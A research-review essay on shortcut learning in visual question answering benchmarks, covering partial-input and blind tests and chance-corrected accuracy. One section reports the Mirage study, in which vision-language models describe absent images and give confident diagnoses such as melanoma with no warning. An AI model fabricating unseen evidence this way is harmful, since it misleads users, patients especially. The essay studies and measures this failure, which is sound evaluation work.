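Two common practices had hidden the problem. VQA-CP had no separate set of questions for adjusting a method's settings, so most researchers adjusted them on the test questions. They also checked that a method still worked under ordinary conditions by retraining it on VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common, so avoiding the common answer barely lowers the score. Teney and colleagues recommend testing a single trained model under both conditions. They also recommend concentrating on questions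 whose answer is not "yes", "no" or a number, because random answering gets almost none of those right. On such questions, penalizing the ordinary network for giving the correct answer when shown a random image raised its VQA-CP score from 43.95% to 45.99% but lowered its score on the held-out questions from 55.66% to 53.40%.

### Combining words with objects

Balanced pairs and VQA-CP both target shortcuts that use only the question. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, looked for shortcuts that also use the image. If a question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, the answer is nearly always "tennis". A model that follows this rule has to use the image, but it fails on "What sport field is in the background?" when the field behind the tennis players is for soccer.

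To find such rules, they reduced each example in VQA v2's training set to a list of the words in the question, the objects that an image program detected, and the answer. A search program then found combinations that occurred repeatedly. For a set $X$ of words and objects and an answer $a$, the rule "if $X$, answer $a$" has

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{number of examples with } X \text{ and answer } a}{\text{number of examples with } X}.$$

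Dancette and colleagues kept about 1.12 million rules, each with a confidence of at least 30%. About 90% of them combined words with objects. The racket rule applied to 667 training examples and was right for 98% of them, and it did equally well on new examples. A classifier that only looked up and combined these rules scored 42.26%, close to the 44.12% of a question-only network.

The researchers then collected the 63,298 validation questions for which every applicable rule gave a wrong answer. UpDown, a standard model, scored 63.52% on all the validation questions but 33.91% on these counterexamples. ViLBERT, which had also trained on a large collection of captioned images, scored 67.77% and 39.24%. Seven methods that had raised UpDown's score on VQA-CP changed its score on the counterexamples by −1.7 to +0.5 points. This is further evidence that those methods had adapted to VQA-CP's construction.

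The drop on the counterexamples can't all come from shortcuts, since questions with unusual answers are probably harder in other ways too. Comparing a model's individual predictions with a rule's is more informative. One rule answers "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the picture contains a skateboard. UpDown and ViLBERT both gave the same answer as the rule on all 31 validation examples where it applied, including the four where it was wrong. But four errors are few, and with over a million rules, some would match a model's mistakes by chance.

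### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of these results often run together three claims about a test and a model.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A system can pass the test without the ability. | A model that receives only part of the input scores well above the majority baseline. |
| This model passes the test that way. | The model keeps its answer when the rest of the input changes so that a different answer is right. |
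| This model lacks the ability. | The model fails wherever shortcuts don't help, including on examples that are otherwise familiar and no harder. |

A partial-input test directly supports only the claim that a system can pass a benchmark without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The test trains a new model on the reduced input, so the model can use only the clues that remain there. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) points out that this model's score measures the dataset. A model trained on the full input may have learned something else.

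Elazar and colleagues also reject the alternative of withholding part of the input from a finished model, because a model that has always received two sentences may behave oddly when it receives one. If its answer stays the same, it may have been ignoring the missing sentence, or it may just happen to react that way to an unfamiliar kind of input. The same uncertainty affects blind tests of large vision-language models, because these tests usually withhold the image from a finished model.

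Even a model that does take a shortcut may have the ability the test is meant to measure. A student who recognises the answer to a sum without working it out may still be able to add. An examiner can find out only by setting a sum whose answer the student doesn't recognise.

### Why a failed partial-input test doesn't clear a dataset

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a model given only part of the input does no better than the baseline. Feng and colleagues constructed an example by adding one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F), so that the two together determine the label.

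| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once. Knowing one code word therefore leaves all three labels equally likely, while knowing both settles the matter:

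$$p(\text{label} \mid \text{A}) = p(\text{label} \mid \text{B}) = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad p(\text{entailment} \mid \text{A and B}) = 1.$$

In the simplest version, the dataset contains only these nine combinations. A model given only the premises or only the hypotheses scores 33.3%, so the dataset passes both checks. A model given the full input can score 100% by memorising the table, without understanding English.

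Real datasets contain milder patterns of this kind. Gururangan and colleagues report that every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise in 8.8% of SNLI's entailment examples, compared with 0.2% of the other examples. A model needs both sentences to detect this overlap. The racket rule is a visual equivalent, since neither the words "what sport" nor a racket in the image is enough to determine the answer.

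Feng and colleagues also looked for hidden patterns in SNLI by giving a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it now solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one case, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The model switched from "entailment" to "contradiction", which was right because the boy in the premise was smiling at the camera. Similar training examples also had people smiling at cameras. The word is reasonable evidence about the boy's mood, but using it does not require working out what the premise means.

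A partial-input test can also miss clues in the part it examines if the model used is too weak to find them. SWAG is a dataset in which a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a scene. A language model generated the wrong endings, and a filter kept those that fooled a set of simple classifiers. A stronger model, BERT, soon did well on the dataset anyway. *HellaSwag* (2019) repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier to fool, but BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75% instead of dropping to chance, because the machine-written endings differed too much from the human ones. Passing such a check shows only that a dataset resists the classifiers used in it.

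### Why a successful one doesn't convict a model

One can test whether a full-input model ignores the premise by changing the premise and checking whether the model's prediction changes. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) started from examples that a simple classifier or a hypothesis-only model had labeled correctly, because these were the most likely to contain giveaways. They then rewrote each premise by hand so that a different label became correct, and left the hypothesis unchanged. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise contradicted it by describing a girl walking an ox through a green field. In the edited premise, she sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara.

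This is the written equivalent of a balanced pair. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer after the edit, so any answer that had been right would now be wrong. The researchers tested RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of the model in Joshi and colleagues' study, after ordinary training on SNLI. It averaged 73% on the 300 edited SNLI examples, although a hypothesis-only version had scored 70% on the ordinary test. The model clearly used the premise, even though it could often have answered correctly without it. A simple classifier that had both sentences but only counted words and short phrases scored 16% on the same examples.

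Another 300 edited examples came from a related task, in which a model must judge whether new information makes a statement more or less likely. For example, if a man is sitting in a restaurant, learning that he is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is already eating. The full model was right about 75% of the time on these edited examples.

The second half of the paper's title is too strong, however, because RoBERTa seems to use the premise in most cases but a shortcut in some. It scored 91% on ordinary SNLI examples, so it lost about 18 points when the giveaways pointed to the wrong label. On the edited examples, it scored 90% when the label changed from contradiction to entailment but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment, with 50 examples of each. Srikanth and Rudinger also found a small cluster of examples on which the model was confident of the right label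 before the edit and stayed confident of that label after the edit had made it wrong. They attribute this to giveaways that were strong enough to override the context.

### Swapping inputs at random

Editing 600 examples by hand took a lot of work and covered only one model. Elazar and colleagues automated the idea to compare many models. Their test replaces the premise with one from a randomly chosen example. Two unrelated sentences neither support nor contradict each other, so the right label is nearly always "neutral". Among the examples that a model first labelled as something other than neutral, they define its attentiveness as the share whose label changes after the swap.

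The results depended heavily on the dataset. On RTE, a small inference dataset, models changed their answers after a swap 97% to 100% of the time. On MultiNLI, which has many giveaways, they did so 47% to 82% of the time. Three reading-comprehension datasets also had giveaways, since models trained on part of the input beat the baseline by 32 to 71 points, but full models still changed more than 95% of their answers after a swap. A high partial-input score is therefore a poor guide to whether a full model uses the rest of its input. A low score was more informative, since models trained on datasets with few giveaways nearly always used the rest.

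Elazar and colleagues also tested two vision-language models of the time, BLIP and ViLT, after training them on VQA v2. Replacing the image changed about 64% to 65% of their answers, and replacing the question changed about 89%. By the study's measure, the models depended more on the question than on the image, although the paper states the reverse. Even a model that always answered correctly would change fewer than 100% of its answers when the image was replaced, because the right answer sometimes stays the same. For example, the answer to whether there is an elephant is "no" for most pictures. In a hand check of 25 swapped images, the right answer stayed the same four times.

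Attentiveness can also move in the opposite direction from accuracy. GPT-3 changed 92.9% of its MultiNLI answers with no worked examples in its prompt, but only 62.0% with three for each label, even though the examples made it more accurate on the ordinary test. Adding randomly swapped pairs to the training data of the model T5-large raised its attentiveness on MultiNLI from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

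A model could score high on this test without being able to draw inferences. It could just check whether the two sentences share any words, since randomly paired sentences rarely do. It would be using both inputs, as the test requires, but still taking a shortcut. Hand-edited premises are a stricter test because they stay on the same subject as the hypothesis.

### When answering from part of the input takes skill

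The claim that a system can pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure also needs care with recent models. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. All 12 did well above chance. GPT-5 chose the right option for 55.7% of the questions in ARC, a test of school science.

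The researchers read 180 of the written explanations that three of the models produced on ARC. Some described shallow tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, one model picked the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. It no longer chose correctly when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer to the hidden question. But more explanations described recalling facts, ruling out false statements or working out the missing question. When models guessed the question, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if they then chose the right option, and 9% of the time if they chose a wrong one.

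Written explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that the questions were in the training data. Still, a model that reconstructs a science question from its options and then answers it has used some of the knowledge the test is meant to measure. *BenchMarker* (2026), a set of tools for checking multiple-choice tests, distinguishes this from other ways of answering without the question. It prompts a model to choose an answer from the options alone and to guess the question, then uses a model to judge how close the guess was.

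This defence doesn't apply to tests of vision. A model may need scientific knowledge to reconstruct a missing question, but reasoning from the text doesn't require it to look at the picture. If a model can work out the answer without the image, the item doesn't test its vision, however skilful the reasoning.

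## What changes when the concept is applied to large vision-language models

When Geirhos and colleagues defined shortcuts in 2020, most of their examples were networks trained for a single task on data that researchers could inspect. The definition rests on four assumptions about such networks, none of which fully holds for a large vision-language model.

### What the original definition assumes

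One assumption in diagnosing shortcuts is that researchers know the training data. In the stars-and-moons experiment, they knew that location was available as a shortcut. Outsiders can rarely check which shortcuts were available to a large vision-language model, because its developers seldom publish the data.

The definition also assumes that the usual test comes from the same source as the training data. A benchmark for vision-language models is a new set of questions, and nobody outside the company that built a model knows how closely its training data resemble them. This makes it hard to say what would count as a shifted test, meaning one that differs from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues suggest detecting a shift by training a classifier to tell two datasets apart, but that requires examples from both.

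A picture of a cow on a beach tests a classifier under distribution shift if all the cows in its training data stood on grass. When a model is trained on much of the public web, its training data probably includes cows on beaches, perhaps even the photographs reprinted in papers on shortcut learning. If the model recognises the cow, it may have learned what cows look like, or only that they sometimes appear with sand. If it fails, nobody can check how rare such pictures were in its training data.

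A classifier's task is fixed by its labels, whereas a prompt can give a vision-language model a new task with every question. Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *TopoPerception*, compare two prompts that ask for an image's category, one of which adds "Based on its texture". They call shape a potential shortcut under the plain prompt and say that the added words eliminate it. It seems more accurate to say that the added words make shape a shortcut, even though the image and the model stay the same. The plain prompt doesn't ask for any particular feature, so answering by shape is acceptable. The other prompt asks for texture, but a model can ignore that instruction, answer by shape and still be right about an ordinary cat.

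Finally, many questions for vision-language models require knowledge from text as well as the picture. The original examples did not allow for such background knowledge, because a network that starts with random weights can learn about cows only from its training pictures.

Much of the concept still applies if researchers define the change in conditions relative to the test instead of the training data. They can alter a picture so that a different answer becomes right, as in a balanced pair, and see whether the model's answer changes too. This test works whatever the model was trained on. However, it doesn't identify the cause of a failure, because an unfamiliar kind of picture can lead to the same wrong answer as a shortcut.

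Worked examples in a prompt act as a small training set that researchers control. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on the shortcuts that language models pick up from such examples. For instance, if all the example sentences about cities are negative, a model may label the next sentence about a city negative too. The original definition fits this case well because a tester can see the misleading pattern and reverse it. Zero-shot tests have no worked examples, so the shortcuts models use in them must come from somewhere else.

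### Newer definitions

Brown and colleagues define a non-visual shortcut as any pattern, whatever its origin, that makes the image unnecessary for a task designed to measure visual understanding. This is closer to what earlier sections called a shortcut opportunity, because it describes a test's questions and doesn't require any model to use the pattern or to fail when conditions change.

They divide these shortcuts into two kinds. Knowledge-based shortcuts come from what the language model learned in its earlier training, and statistical shortcuts come from patterns in the benchmark's questions and answers, such as the many counting questions whose answer is "2". When they compared three sizes of one model, scores without images rose with the size of the language model on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench. This fits the idea that MMMU's shortcuts depend more on knowledge than VSI-Bench's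 do.

The two kinds can overlap. When Brown and colleagues trained a simple program to predict the sizes of objects in VSI-Bench without the videos, it relied almost entirely on the average size of each category. Dishwashers, for instance, barely vary in size. Their average height is both a regularity of the benchmark and a fact that a language model could have learned from a kitchen catalogue.

Zhou and colleagues instead distinguish statistical shortcuts, which are visible only across many examples, from semantic shortcuts, which are visible in a single item, such as the question about the shape of a "round dirt circle." They argue that benchmarks for vision-language models are mainly vulnerable to semantic shortcuts because models usually answer them zero-shot. This understates the risk of statistical shortcuts if a model has trained on similar questions. After LLaVA-Video-7B trained on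 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates, its score without the video rose by 18.8 points, almost as much as its score with the video, which rose by 20.4 points. A developer could include such questions in training without seeing the test.

A third definition covers questions that come with several images. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) say that a model takes the single-image shortcut when it answers such a question from only one of the images. Showing the model one image at a time exposes this shortcut, but withholding all the images doesn't, because the model does use visual evidence. Cho and colleagues make an exception for questions that ask a model to find the right page of a document, because finding that page is the point of the question, even though the page may contain the whole answer.

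### The height of a refrigerator

"How tall is the refrigerator?" is Brown and colleagues' own example of a question that a model can answer from knowledge. Whether that is a fault depends partly on what a photograph can reveal. In a simple camera, an object's height in the picture is

$$h = \frac{fH}{d},$$

where $H$ is its real height, $d$ is its distance and $f$ is the camera's focal length. A refrigerator twice as tall and twice as far away looks exactly as big. Anyone who wants to recover $H$ from a single picture therefore needs to know the size of something. If a kitchen counter beside the refrigerator comes halfway up it, and counters are usually about 90 cm high, then the refrigerator is about 180 cm tall. This is good visual reasoning, and it would be impossible without background knowledge.

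Knowledge of refrigerators themselves is useful too, as long as the picture can outweigh it. Suppose a model knows that refrigerators average 175 cm, with a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of 20 cm, and the picture suggests that this one is only 90 cm tall, with an uncertainty of $\sigma_p$. If the two sources of error are independent and follow normal distributions, the best estimate is

$$\hat{H} = w \times 175 + (1 - w) \times 90, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_k^2}.$$

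With a clear view and a counter for comparison, $\sigma_p$ might be 5 cm, which gives knowledge a weight of 0.06 and an estimate of 95 cm. In a blurred picture with nothing for comparison, $\sigma_p$ might be 40 cm, which gives knowledge a weight of 0.8 and an estimate of 158 cm. Relying mostly on knowledge is sensible in the second case. A model that uses the shortcut gives knowledge a weight of 1 and outputs 175 cm in both cases.

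For a refrigerator of ordinary height, estimating from the picture and guessing from prior knowledge give nearly the same number, so a test that contains only ordinary refrigerators can't distinguish them. This is a defect if the test is meant to measure vision. The model is at fault only if it still answers 175 cm when a clear picture shows a refrigerator no higher than the counter. If the purpose is to help someone plan a kitchen, a good guess from knowledge may be enough. Brown and colleagues leave this decision to the benchmark's designer, who can vary the answers, rewrite the question or "accept the bias".

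### How far the concept stretches

The concept is worth keeping mainly because it still predicts where test scores will mislead. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* argues that a test that is valid for people may rest on assumptions that fail for AI systems, which can memorise material, retrieve near matches or exploit shortcuts. An examiner can usually assume that a student who is given a diagram will look at it, but the usual training of a vision-language model does not guarantee that the model will use an image it is given.

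The concept has also helped researchers find failures they might otherwise have missed. Cho and colleagues describe the single-image shortcut, which arises in questions with several images, as the counterpart of the language prior. They devised a test for it and found signs of it in all 31 open-source models they checked.

The objection is that "shortcut" has become a name for any unwanted way of answering. Song and colleagues repeat the 2020 definition almost word for word, but their survey covers much more than that definition allows. It includes a preference for options in a certain position, sensitivity to a missing colon in the prompt, and changes in performance when a text is rewritten in Shakespearean English. A preference for the first option doesn't raise the score on a test whose right answers are spread evenly across positions, and sensitivity to a colon isn't a way of solving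 a task. These are real weaknesses, but they don't let a model score well without the ability that a test is meant to measure.

Other entries on the list fit the concept better. Given the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99", a language model may report that Gates founded Microsoft, although the sentence describes a visit. Reporting the best-known link between two names would give the right answer for many sentences, but not for this one. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages in a simple letter-shifting cipher when the shift was 1, 3 or 13, the most common values, but fewer than 3% for every other shift. A test that used only those three shifts would greatly overstate its ability to decipher.

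The objection is therefore right about how some researchers use the word, but it doesn't invalidate the concept. Calling an error a shortcut explains something only if the rule that produced the error also gets good scores elsewhere. Brown and colleagues' definition omits this requirement, which does little harm while they are judging questions. It would do more harm if someone counted the questions a model could answer without the image and treated the total as a measure of how often the model doesn't use the image.

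### Morgan's Canon for machine learning

Defining a shortcut well doesn't settle what to conclude when a model might be using one. Geirhos and colleagues borrow a rule from the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, who studied animal minds. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, the best-known version of the rule, from 1894, is that researchers shouldn't explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan had a dog that learned to open a gate after accidentally lifting the latch with its head. Someone who saw the dog only after it had learned to do this might have thought that it understood latches.

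"Morgan's Canon for machine learning" replaces the lower faculties with shortcuts. As an argument about a particular model, it runs as follows.

1. The model scored well on a test designed to measure some ability.
2. Shortcut learning can adequately explain the score.
3. Researchers shouldn't credit a system with a high-level ability when a lower process adequately explains what it did.
4. So they shouldn't credit this model with the ability on the strength of this score.

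The second premise needs more evidence than it usually gets. A shortcut that could have produced the score doesn't adequately explain it if the model's individual answers don't fit the shortcut. For example, the model in Srikanth and Rudinger's experiment could often have ignored the premise text but usually didn't. Similarly, if a model scores 70% with images and 45% without them, a non-visual shortcut doesn't explain the 25-point difference.

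The third premise depends on a ranking of processes from low to high. Geirhos and colleagues put picking up a simple correlation near the bottom and understanding a scene much higher. This ranking suits a classifier that responds to grass, but not a vision-language model that works out an answer from nineteenth-century history without using the cartoon. Reading a label in the cartoon would arguably take less sophistication. The non-visual route is a shortcut, however sophisticated it is, because it bypasses the vision that the test is meant to measure.

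Ranking explanations by simplicity doesn't solve the problem. Morgan himself warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Dancette and colleagues' classifier relied on over a million rules, and it is far from obvious that this is simpler than recognising what the pictures show. OECS describes the same difficulty with animals. Because chimpanzees are closely related to people, attributing human-like causal learning to them might require assuming fewer evolutionary changes but more mental processes.

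A narrower version of the rule avoids these problems. OECS suggests that researchers first rule out processes they have independent reason to expect. Learning by association occurs in nearly all vertebrates and even in honeybees, so it is a sensible first explanation to test in a new species. Likewise, experiments have shown that many models can answer questions about pictures from the text alone, so anyone who claims that a score demonstrates vision should rule this out first. What researchers already know about such models justifies this check, without a general preference for low or simple explanations.

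Readers may also dispute how much the conclusion denies. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner distinguishes a weak reading, on which researchers remain undecided when both explanations fit, from a strong one, on which they assume the lower process until someone proves otherwise. Curry, in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, says that people have often misread the Canon as a blanket condemnation of explanations that appeal to minds. Only the weak reading follows from the argument above, because a test that doesn't distinguish between two explanations is no evidence for either. Geirhos and colleagues seem to intend the weak reading, since they add that networks may well acquire high-level abilities.

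### The same standard for people and machines

Geirhos and colleagues cite Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* for the claim that the Canon applies to machine learning. The Canon protects against anthropomorphism, which is crediting animals or machines with human traits on too little evidence. Buckner's paper mostly warns about the opposite mistake, which the Canon does not protect against. Buckner calls it anthropofabulation, and it consists of measuring animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of what people do.

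Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, describes players of the computer game Fallout 4 who discovered that building copper statues of a baseball player earned a little experience. Some spent twelve hours building and dismantling tens of thousands of them. People blame the game's badly designed reward, which its makers fix, and nobody concludes that the players are incapable of real learning. Buckner argues that critics should judge a machine that exploits a bad reward in the same way.

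The argument also applies to questions about pictures. People often answered the original VQA questions correctly without seeing the pictures, which doesn't cast doubt on their eyesight, so a model's success without images shouldn't count against its vision either. *Anthropocentric bias* (2024) criticises a related double standard in research on language models, where poor performance is taken as proof that an ability is missing but good performance isn't taken as proof that it is present. Some of this caution is reasonable, because shortcuts are known to be another possible explanation for good scores. But poor scores can also have other explanations, and researchers should look for those just as hard.

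Equal treatment doesn't excuse a model that fails when conditions change. Buckner explicitly sets aside the criticism that networks' strategies transfer badly to very different tasks or stimuli, which is close to the central worry about shortcuts. A hospital needs to know whether a system that reads X-rays will work there, and comparing the system's faults with doctors' faults doesn't establish that.

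### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. A system can therefore fail a test even though it has the ability. For example, babies know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, but they still drop their toys because their hands are clumsy.

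Removing such obstacles can also confirm that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee's vocal tract may be unsuited to speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he didn't need to speak, his failure was better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn grammar.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give machines human limitations, give people machine limitations, or adapt the task to each. The second method changed how researchers understood some patterns that look meaningless to people but that image classifiers confidently label as familiar objects. Classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when people had to do the same, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. For example, "crossword puzzle" described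 a pattern of grey bars better than "bagel" did, even though people didn't think the pattern was a crossword puzzle.

Vision-language models have limitations of their own, including refusals and unreadable answers. Zhou and colleagues point out that many image encoders also resize a picture or cut it into pieces, which can distort its layout before it reaches the language model. This distortion counts as a limit on performance if the question is whether the language model can reason about layouts, but as a lack of competence if the question is whether the whole system, including the encoder, can see them. Buckner warns that people can define "competence" to suit their purposes, so that a disagreement about values looks like one about facts.

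Firestone's treatment of texture and shape has this problem. He concludes from networks that learned to use shape from repainted photographs that ordinary networks could have used it too but had never needed to. But training on the repainted photographs gave the networks different weights. The experiment shows that this kind of network can learn to use shape, but not that the original networks already could.

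A fairer test of a vision-language model would leave the model unchanged and add a control question. Suppose a tester shows the model a waist-high refrigerator and it gives the height as 175 cm. The tester could also ask whether the refrigerator or the counter beside it is taller. If the model correctly answers that they are the same height, it can detect the refrigerator's relative height but failed to use it in its estimate. If it answers that the refrigerator is taller, either it can't detect that the heights match or its learned associations about refrigerators affected this answer too. Replacing the refrigerator with a plain box of the same size would help distinguish these two explanations.

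## What large vision-language models score without the image

In a blind test, a large vision-language model receives a benchmark's questions without the pictures. Unlike the question-only networks of earlier research, it normally hasn't been trained on questions from the same dataset, so its score mostly reflects what it learned from other data and what it can infer from the wording.

### The first broad blind tests

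*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* examined six benchmarks. It first tested eight language models that take no images. For 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA, a school science benchmark, at least six of the eight models answered correctly. The same was true for 46.2% of the questions in AI2D, which asks about diagrams. The table shows the scores of GPT-4V, a leading vision-language model of the time, with and without the images. The last column is the vision-blind gap, the score with images minus the score without them.

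| Benchmark | Random choice | Without images | With images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 22.1% | 45.1% | 53.6% | 8.5 |
| AI2D | 23.8% | 62.5% | 75.3% | 12.8 |
| ScienceQA | 24.2% | 68.2% | 81.4% | 13.2 |
| MathVista | 17.9% | 25.4% | 44.7% | 19.3 |
| SEED | 24.3% | 28.4% | 71.6% | 43.2 |
| MMBench | 0.0% | 17.6% | 69.6% | 52.0 |

*Cambrian-1* (2024), which tested more than 15 vision models as the image-processing part of vision-language models, also examined existing benchmarks critically. It groups MMMU, AI2D, ScienceQA and MathVista as tests of knowledge, and SEED and MMBench as general tests. The gap between GPT-4V's scores with and without the image averages 13 points on the knowledge tests and 48 on the general ones. A score without the image therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark, so one benchmark cannot show how much a model depends on images in general.

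The first of these studies also built a new benchmark, MMStar, from questions in the existing ones. The researchers dropped every question that more than two of the eight language models could answer, and people then checked that the remaining questions needed the picture. This left 1,500 questions, on which the best of 16 models, a high-resolution version of GPT-4V, scored 57.1%.

### Descriptions of pictures that nobody sent

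A blind score counts right answers but doesn't record whether the model detected that the picture was missing. In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured both. They call it a mirage when a model describes a picture it never received and shows no sign of doubt.

To measure how often models describe pictures they were not given, researchers wrote 200 questions about pictures in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, birds and licence plates, and sent them without the pictures. All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced such descriptions, called mirages, more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas licence plate and a crowd of exactly 98 people. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with anatomical details.

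GPT-5 judged the responses. The measure is a little broader than the definition of a mirage, because it counts every response that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty, even a bare answer that described nothing. The figure is best understood as the share of responses that gave the user no warning. The method seems reliable for measuring this, at least when there is no real picture. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) used the same instructions with a different judge model and compared its verdicts with people's. On responses to blank images, agreement was at least 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

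Mirage rates depend heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction common in benchmark testing, to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models failed to warn that the image was missing 90% to 100% of the time. When Ahmed and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with blank and mismatched pictures, an instruction to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. Models flagged missing pictures more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that researchers use, but this difference disappeared when the prompt said "Number of attachments: 1".

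In a medical experiment, Asadi and colleagues again falsely claimed that an image was attached. They asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of image, such as a brain scan or a photograph of a mole, but attached nothing. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and non-answers combined, and they included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Because of the false claim, the experiment is closer to a case where software records an upload and then loses the file. It doesn't show what happens when a patient forgets to attach an image.

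### Six benchmarks without their images

For the main experiment, Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Three were medical or biological: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions). The other three were MMMU-Pro, the harder successor to MMMU, and two sets of questions about videos.

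The prompts were the same with and without the image, and they didn't mention when it was missing. Most required the model to select an answer. This is a good way to test how well a model can answer from the text alone, because few answers are lost to refusals. It also means that the model couldn't follow those instructions without answering.

Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. The averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top. In Asadi and colleagues' own counts, Gemini-3-Pro gained more from the images than it scored without them on at least two benchmarks. It answered 758 of the 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions (37.9%) without images and scored 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. These results contradict their statement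 that, for every model and benchmark, the score without images was larger than the further gain from adding them.

The percentages of accuracy kept are the score without images divided by the score with them, so they include lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images (47.9%) and scored 76.0% with them, a ratio of 0.63. This study used the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, so a model that picked at random would score about 25% and would appear to keep a third of GPT-5.1's accuracy with images.

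To correct for this, suppose that a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If $c$ is the chance level, its accuracy is

$$a = k + (1 - k)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}.$$

With $c = 0.25$, GPT-5.1 knew 30.6% of the answers without images and 68.0% with them. The factor $1 - c$ cancels when one share is divided by the other, which leaves

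$$\frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c} = \frac{47.9 - 25}{76.0 - 25} \approx 0.45.$$

GPT-5.1 therefore kept a little less than half of its above-chance score without the image. With the ten-option version's chance level of 12.8%, the same two scores would give a fraction of 0.56, so the result depends on which version the testers used.

The next table shows the same calculation for three of the models on two benchmarks. MedXpertQA-MM has five options, so its chance level is 20%.

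| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Gap | Plain ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 28.1 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 18.4 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 36.4 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 21.6 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 16.7 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
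| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 39.9 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Gemini-3-Pro scored lower than its predecessor without images and much higher with them. Declining to answer more often may partly explain its lower scores without images, but it can't explain the higher scores with them.

The correction matters most for yes-or-no questions, such as the 430 in the study's version of VQA-RAD. A model that scored 75% with the images and 50% by guessing without them would have a plain ratio of 0.67 but a corrected ratio of 0. Averaging plain ratios over benchmarks with different chance levels therefore makes the text look more informative than it is.

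The correction assumes that a model guesses evenly among all the options when it doesn't know the answer, which models rarely do. A model that can rule out two of four options and guesses between the other two scores 50% on average, and the formula counts it as knowing a third of the answers. That is reasonable if $k$ is meant to measure how much the text helps, but not if it is meant to count the questions the model could answer with confidence.

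### Choosing the right comparison

The difference between the blind score and chance measures how much a benchmark's text gives away. For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, it is 22.9 points. The gap between the scores with and without images measures how much the images helped, and here it is 28.1 points, or about 486 questions. The corrected ratio is useful for comparing benchmarks with different numbers of options.

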